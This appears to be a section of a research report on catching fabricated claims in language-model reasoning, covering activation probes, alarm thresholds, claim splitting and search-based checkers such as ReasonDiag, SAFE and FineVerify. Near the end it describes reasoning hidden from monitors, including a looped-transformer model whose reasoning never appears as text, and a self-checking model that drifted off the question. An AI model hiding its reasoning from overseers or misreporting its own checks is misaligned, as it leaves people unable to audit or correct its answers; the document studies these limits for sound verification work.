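The probe's early misses probably have more to do with the alarm threshold than with a missing signal. The probe separated true from false sentences better at the start of the trace (AUROC 0.89) than at the end (0.82), but few of the early false sentences reached the fixed threshold of 50%. A lower threshold at the start would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

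The second probe's signal rose quickly after an error but fell slowly after a correction, often taking several correct sentences to return to normal. A system that stopped the model whenever this signal was high would interrupt some traces that the model had just repaired.

These results also depend on the labels, which Claude 4.5 assigned to sentences with guidance about whether the final answer was right. Labels for an uncertain stretch of reasoning may therefore reflect how the trace ended, and a probe could score well partly by recognizing difficult questions.

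It is hard to predict how well such detectors would work on an unfamiliar subject. The transfer from names to mathematics is encouraging, but HDM2, a ready-made hallucination detector, had an AUROC of 0.45 in the audit of internet documents, slightly worse than chance. Anyone who uses a probe in a new field would need to test it on labeled examples from that field. Probes also require access to activations, so outside users can't run them on commercial models unless the developer provides that access.

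### Acting on an alarm

Suppose a trace has 50 claims, 5 of them false, and a detector catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. On average, it flags 4 false claims and 4.5 true ones, so fewer than half of its 8.5 alarms are correct. If it catches each false claim independently, the chance of catching all five is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

The detector may not catch each claim independently of the others. If all five claims concern the same invented person, it might catch all of them or none, and the chance of catching all five could be as high as 80%.

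This hypothetical detector is also slightly better than the best probe for names. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would catch about 70% of false claims at the same false-alarm rate, if its scores for true and false claims followed bell curves of equal width. It would have about a 17% chance of catching all five.

Neither detector would work well if the system stopped the model at the first alarm. With a 10% chance of a false alarm on each true claim, a trace of 50 true claims would have only a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of raising no alarm, so the system would stop nearly every sound trace. To stop no more than 5% of them, it could flag only about one true claim in 1,000, and a threshold that strict would miss many more false claims.

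Rereading is a better response because a false alarm adds only a little text. It could help the model correct a slip in logic or recall a fact that needs a better cue. If the model never learned the fact, rereading may replace one guess with another, so removing the claim or marking it as doubtful would be safer.

Removing all the flagged claims would leave about 40.5 true claims and 1 false one, reducing the share of false claims from 10% to 2.4%. The software would have to remove them before the model continued, because later steps could otherwise depend on them.

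To decide whether to abstain, a model needs to apply the detector only to its final answer. Suppose a model would get half of 100 closed-book questions wrong if it answered them all, but abstains whenever the same detector flags its answer. It would withhold 40 wrong answers and 5 right ones. Accuracy would fall from 50% to 45%, but the hallucination ratio would fall from 50% to 10%, and the error rate among attempted answers from 50% to 18%. Obeso and colleagues built a simple system of this kind, which declines to answer when its probe detects a high risk of fabrication.

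A detector could also narrow down which claims to look up with a search engine. Checking only the flagged claims would reduce lookups from 50 to 8 or 9, but the false claim that the detector missed would go unchecked.

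## Checking intermediate claims against outside sources

A model's internal signals can suggest that a claim is made up, but finding the right name or date takes an outside source. A system that checks a reasoning trace this way splits it into single claims, drops those that only repeat the question, searches for evidence on the rest and labels each one. It then repairs the trace, discards it or declines to answer. Published tests report average accuracy gains of about 1 to 9 percentage points, but every step can introduce errors.

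### One trace from start to finish

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, describe ReasonDiag, a tool that finds errors in reasoning traces. Their example is a question about how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model gives the launch year as 1992, though it was 1990, and subtracts from there. Here is a longer, invented version of that trace:

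> The user wants the number of years from Hubble's launch to 2025. NASA launched it in 1992 on the space shuttle Discovery. Some astronomers had probably expected it sooner. So we compute 2025 − 1992. The answer is 33.

A language model usually splits the trace into claims. Gekhman and colleagues told theirs to extract only complete sentences that state a specific piece of information, and to leave out plans, bare names and remarks about the question. The second sentence of the Hubble trace contains two claims, one about the year and one about the shuttle. The "it" in that sentence also has to become "the Hubble Space Telescope", because a search engine won't have the previous sentence. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) calls this rewriting decontextualization.

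The next step removes the first sentence, which only repeats the question. Gekhman and colleagues removed a statement only if the question already contained all its information, so a sentence that repeated the question but added the year 1992 would stay.

Many sentences in a reasoning trace make no checkable claim. Chen and colleagues labeled the 2,030 sentences in 13 traces by hand and found that about 58% could be checked. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypotheticals as claims can penalize a model unfairly. This risk applies to reasoning traces, because a model may write "suppose it was 2011" without asserting it.

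The system then searches for evidence on each remaining claim and labels it.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| NASA launched Hubble in 1992 | Sources give April 1990 | False |
| NASA launched Hubble on the shuttle Discovery | Sources agree | True |
| Some astronomers had expected the launch sooner | Too vague to search for | Undecidable |
| 2025 − 1992 = 33 | Arithmetic, so no search | True, but relies on a false claim |

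To catch problems like the one in the last row, ReasonDiag maps which earlier steps each step depends on. It marks the answer as affected by the false date even though the subtraction is right. A separate logic program tests whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

If the search finds the right year, the system can repair the trace by changing 1992 to 1990, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue to 35. If the search shows only that 1992 is wrong, the system can discard the trace and ask for another. If no attempt passes the check, the system can abstain.

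*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) calls discarding a trace and generating another a "detect-then-retry" policy, and argues that a checker is useful only through its effects. The second trace may contain a different wrong year. Repairing a trace can also fail, and usually did when Lu and colleagues inserted corrections.

### Keeping only verified traces

Gekhman and colleagues estimated how much a model would improve if it answered only from traces whose facts had passed a check. They used the same 100 Gemini 2.5 Flash traces per question that they had used to link false claims in traces to wrong answers.

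| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that recall at least one fact | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those whose recalled facts are all verified | 31.3% | 59.8% |

These figures come from a simulation. For each question, the researchers calculated the share of qualifying traces that led to a right answer, then averaged these shares over all questions. Suppose a question has 100 traces, and 30 of them lead to the right answer. Of the 20 traces whose facts are all verified, 8 lead to the right answer. Picking at random from all the traces gives a 30% chance of a right answer, while picking at random from the verified ones gives a 40% chance.

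Of the 3.4-point gain on SimpleQA Verified, 2.3 points came from keeping only the reasoning traces that recalled any facts, which requires no search. Verification added the other 1.1 points, and it added 1.4 points on EntityQuestions.

A real system would have to generate traces and check the claims in each until one passed. If one trace in five passed, this would take five traces on average. The simulation also excluded 25 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions because one of the groups was empty. A real system would have to abstain on such questions or give an unverified answer.

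However, the experiment may understate how much checking can help, because it excluded statements of the answer itself. A system meant to stop fabrications should check those statements first.

### Checking while the model writes

Filtering finished traces wastes whatever the model wrote after its first mistake. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) check each step before the model writes the next. Each question requires several facts and comes with ten passages, some irrelevant, so the checker uses those passages instead of the web.

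1. The model writes one step, which should state a single relation, such as who directed a film.
2. A separate model, trained for this task, checks the step against the passages and the earlier steps.
3. If the step fails, the checker names the type of error, explains it and suggests what to do instead.
4. The model rewrites the step, with up to three retries, and continues.

Average accuracy across five small and mid-sized models was 76.7% without checking, 85.6% with the separate checker, and 75.2% when the models checked their own steps. Self-checking helped one of the five, Llama 3.1 8B, and hurt the other four.

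The checker's suggestions helped more than its explanations. Llama's accuracy was 77.9% with explanations alone and 85.4% with suggestions alone, as high as with both. Stronger models gained less. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 86.7% to 90.0%, which could be partly chance because this test had only 300 questions.

The test suits the method because Kwon and colleagues kept only questions for which their software could find a complete chain of evidence in the passages, which is the form of reasoning the checker is built for. In a smaller experiment, they removed one necessary passage and trained the checker to write a search query when evidence was missing. Accuracy was 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it. The search covered a fixed collection known to contain the missing passage, so searching the open web would be harder.

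Kwon and colleagues describe the added computation as moderate. The model can take up to ten steps and retry each one up to three times, so at most it would write 40 steps and the checker would run 40 times.

Waiting for a check after each step also slows the model down. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the delay by running checks alongside the reasoning. At intervals, a copy of the model extracts the details that need checking while the original keeps writing. If a check fails, the system deletes everything written since that point and resumes with an explanation of the error. After five failed corrections, it outputs "No solution".

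A trace with no violations therefore takes no longer than usual, although the extra copies use computing power. With these checks, Qwen3-30B completed 87% of a set of telecom support tasks, up from 32%. But the checks enforced logical constraints and company rules, which a program can test quickly and exactly. A web search takes longer and gives a less certain result, so the model might write many more sentences before the search shows that a date was wrong.

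### Checking answers against the question

Agents that search the web can also use search to check their candidate answers. More reasoning effort helped GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus only when it could search. Three of the researchers who found this later developed a way to choose among several attempts. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The method starts by breaking the question into requirements that a right answer must meet. BrowseComp-Plus questions have about 13 requirements each, and questions in the other three tests have three or four.

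The model then searches for an answer. In a separate run, it looks for evidence on each requirement and labels it "supported", "contradicted" or "not found". The score is:

score = supported requirements / all requirements

An answer that meets 11 of 13 requirements scores 0.85. The system stops as soon as an answer scores 1. Otherwise it tries again, up to a set limit, and returns the answer with the highest score.

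| Average over four tests | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Cost per question (GPT-5 mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.2% | 71.3% | $0.11 |
| Four attempts, most common answer | 60.1% | 73.1% | $0.41 |
| Four attempts, highest stated confidence | 65.8% | 75.5% | $0.41 |
| Up to four attempts, FineVerify | 67.4% | 76.9% | $0.45 |

Much of the improvement over one attempt came from having several answers to choose from. For GPT-5 mini, choosing with FineVerify was only 1.6 points more accurate than choosing by stated confidence, a difference of about nine of the 564 questions that could be due to chance. FineVerify's advantage was clearer with more attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, it raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16, while voting for the most common answer hardly helped and the gains from choosing by stated confidence leveled off.

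The checks added only about four cents per question, partly because the system often stopped early. At the price used in these experiments, one cent per web search, looking up every claim in a 50-claim trace would cost 50 cents, plus the cost of having a model read the results. Looking up only the eight or nine claims flagged by the hypothetical detector described earlier would reduce the search cost to about nine cents.

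When Zhao and colleagues counted claims marked "not found" as supported, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, barely better than a single attempt. Giving those claims half credit worked about as well as giving them none.

Wrong answers also met many of the requirements. In a small sample, Gemini 3 Flash marked 81% of the requirements for its wrong answers as supported, and human reviewers disagreed with only a few of these labels. Someone who checked only one or two facts about such an answer would probably find them true.

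FineVerify always returns an answer, even when no answer meets every requirement, and the results cover only accuracy. A developer who wanted fewer fabrications could have the system abstain below a certain score, but the experiments don't show how many right answers would be lost.

### How checks go wrong

#### Splitting

A careless split can turn a false claim into a true one. For example, the false claim "NASA launched it in 1992 on the space shuttle Discovery" might become "Discovery flew in 1992", which is true. Gemini 3 Flash had to check that an author "was nominated twice for a writing award in the 1990s", and it split this into a nomination for one award and a nomination for a second award, which is a different requirement. This was the only faulty split among the 60 that Zhao and colleagues reviewed.

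Extracting a claim for checking can easily drop its conditions. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One existing tool extracts only the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million, which a search could contradict with a figure that includes the overseas departments. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes the opposite danger, in which evidence fits part of a claim but doesn't support all of it.

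Checkers can also make mistakes when claims are left whole. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in its error analysis that checkers sometimes approved a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. *CREDENCE* (2026) notes that a model asked to repair its own splits can create new compound claims while fixing old ones.

Liu and colleagues' method keeps a central claim and attaches each condition separately. If only the year in the French example were wrong, two of the three parts would count as supported, and the check would show which part to repair. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the method's factuality scores, which range from 0 to 1, differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average, compared with about 0.09 for VeriScore. Biographies contain many simple facts, so the benefit might be larger for text with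 more conditions.

#### Missing evidence

Some facts aren't on the web, and others are there but hard for software to reach. One question Zhao and colleagues used depended on how many mammography machines Finland had per million people in 2023. The OECD's page showed 2022 data by default, and a reader had to click a control to see 2023. The checker couldn't click it, so it answered "not found" for a requirement that the right answer met.

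This may be one reason live searches are less reliable than searches of a fixed collection. When at least one of GPT-5 mini's attempts was right, FineVerify chose a right answer 99.2% of the time on BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed collection, and 89.0% on DeepSearchQA, which uses the live web.

ReasonDiag marks a claim as an error if the sources conflict or the search finds none, so that users miss as few errors as possible. It found 80% of the errors in the hand-labeled traces, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5, when simply asked whether each sentence was wrong, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Missing evidence probably explains only some of ReasonDiag's false alarms, because its logic program also flags any small logical leap or unstated assumption.

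#### Wrong sources

Even carefully built tests contain mistakes. Zhao and colleagues used FineVerify's labels to find ten faulty questions among 200 from BrowseComp-Plus. In one, the writer of an article about *The Little Mermaid* was mistaken for an architecture medalist with the same name. Kwon and colleagues found a question whose official answer gave a film director's nationality as Lebanese, while the supplied passage described her as Palestinian.

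Web pages have similar problems, and checkers sometimes miss them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* also reports that checkers accepted ambiguous or outdated evidence. A mistake that a model learned from a popular web page is especially hard to catch, because a search may return the same page as confirmation.

#### A judge with the same weaknesses

The same model often writes a claim and checks it. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, self-checking sometimes made matters worse. In one case, a model checking its own work on a question about Tucson shifted the reasoning to Phoenix. When the passages didn't give Phoenix's population, the model generated an instruction to use external sources.

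A separate judge also needs evidence to check claims against. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports that existing models for scoring reasoning steps, which mostly judge logic in mathematics, did no better than majority voting on questions that depend on retrieved documents.

A model can check its own answers fairly well when it has evidence to read. In FineVerify, human reviewers agreed with 96.6% of GPT-5 mini's labels and 95.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's. But the samples were small, and four of Gemini's six mistakes favored a wrong answer. If 4% of labels were wrong and errors were independent, a list of 13 labels would contain at least one mistake about 41% of the time.

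### Reasoning that the text leaves out

Checking a trace works best if the trace shows how the model reached its answer, but a trace may not show this. Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled the year of Mary Engle Pennington's induction after a trace with almost no checkable claims, and the trace could have looked the same if the model had invented the year. In the chemistry experiments, putting a false claim in the trace rarely changed the answer, so correcting a claim there might also have had little effect.

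*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests for missing steps by giving the trace to a second model, with instructions to follow it exactly and use no other knowledge. If the second model can't reach the same answer, the trace probably leaves out something the answer depended on. The test checks whether a trace is complete, not whether it is true, so a trace that states an invented date outright would pass.

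Outside users often can't check the original trace, though developers can. Chen and colleagues point out that chat services such as ChatGPT often summarize the reasoning or hide parts of it. A summary can omit the false claim that led to the answer, so finding no errors in the summary is only weak evidence that the full trace has none.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra with "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer, in which part of the network runs repeatedly. This uses computing power more efficiently, but it means that some of the model's reasoning never appears as text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

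### Checks that need only the answer

Several checks still work when the reasoning is hidden. FineVerify, for example, needs only the question, the candidate answers and a search tool. For the question about John Mylopoulos, it could search for evidence of an AAAI fellowship in 2005 without the trace. Checking a short factual answer may take only one such search, while its trace may contain dozens of claims that the user will never rely on.

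VeriScore and TriQua can check the claims in a long answer, and a judge like HalluHard's can check any sources the answer cites. Neither these checks nor comparing repeated answers requires access to the model's reasoning traces.

None of these checks can correct a mistake before the model builds on it. With an agent, checking only the final answer may be too late, because the agent may already have changed a database or sent a message. Bhat and colleagues' system therefore checks such actions separately. It reads the proposed action directly instead of inferring it from the reasoning, and holds the action until the check is complete.
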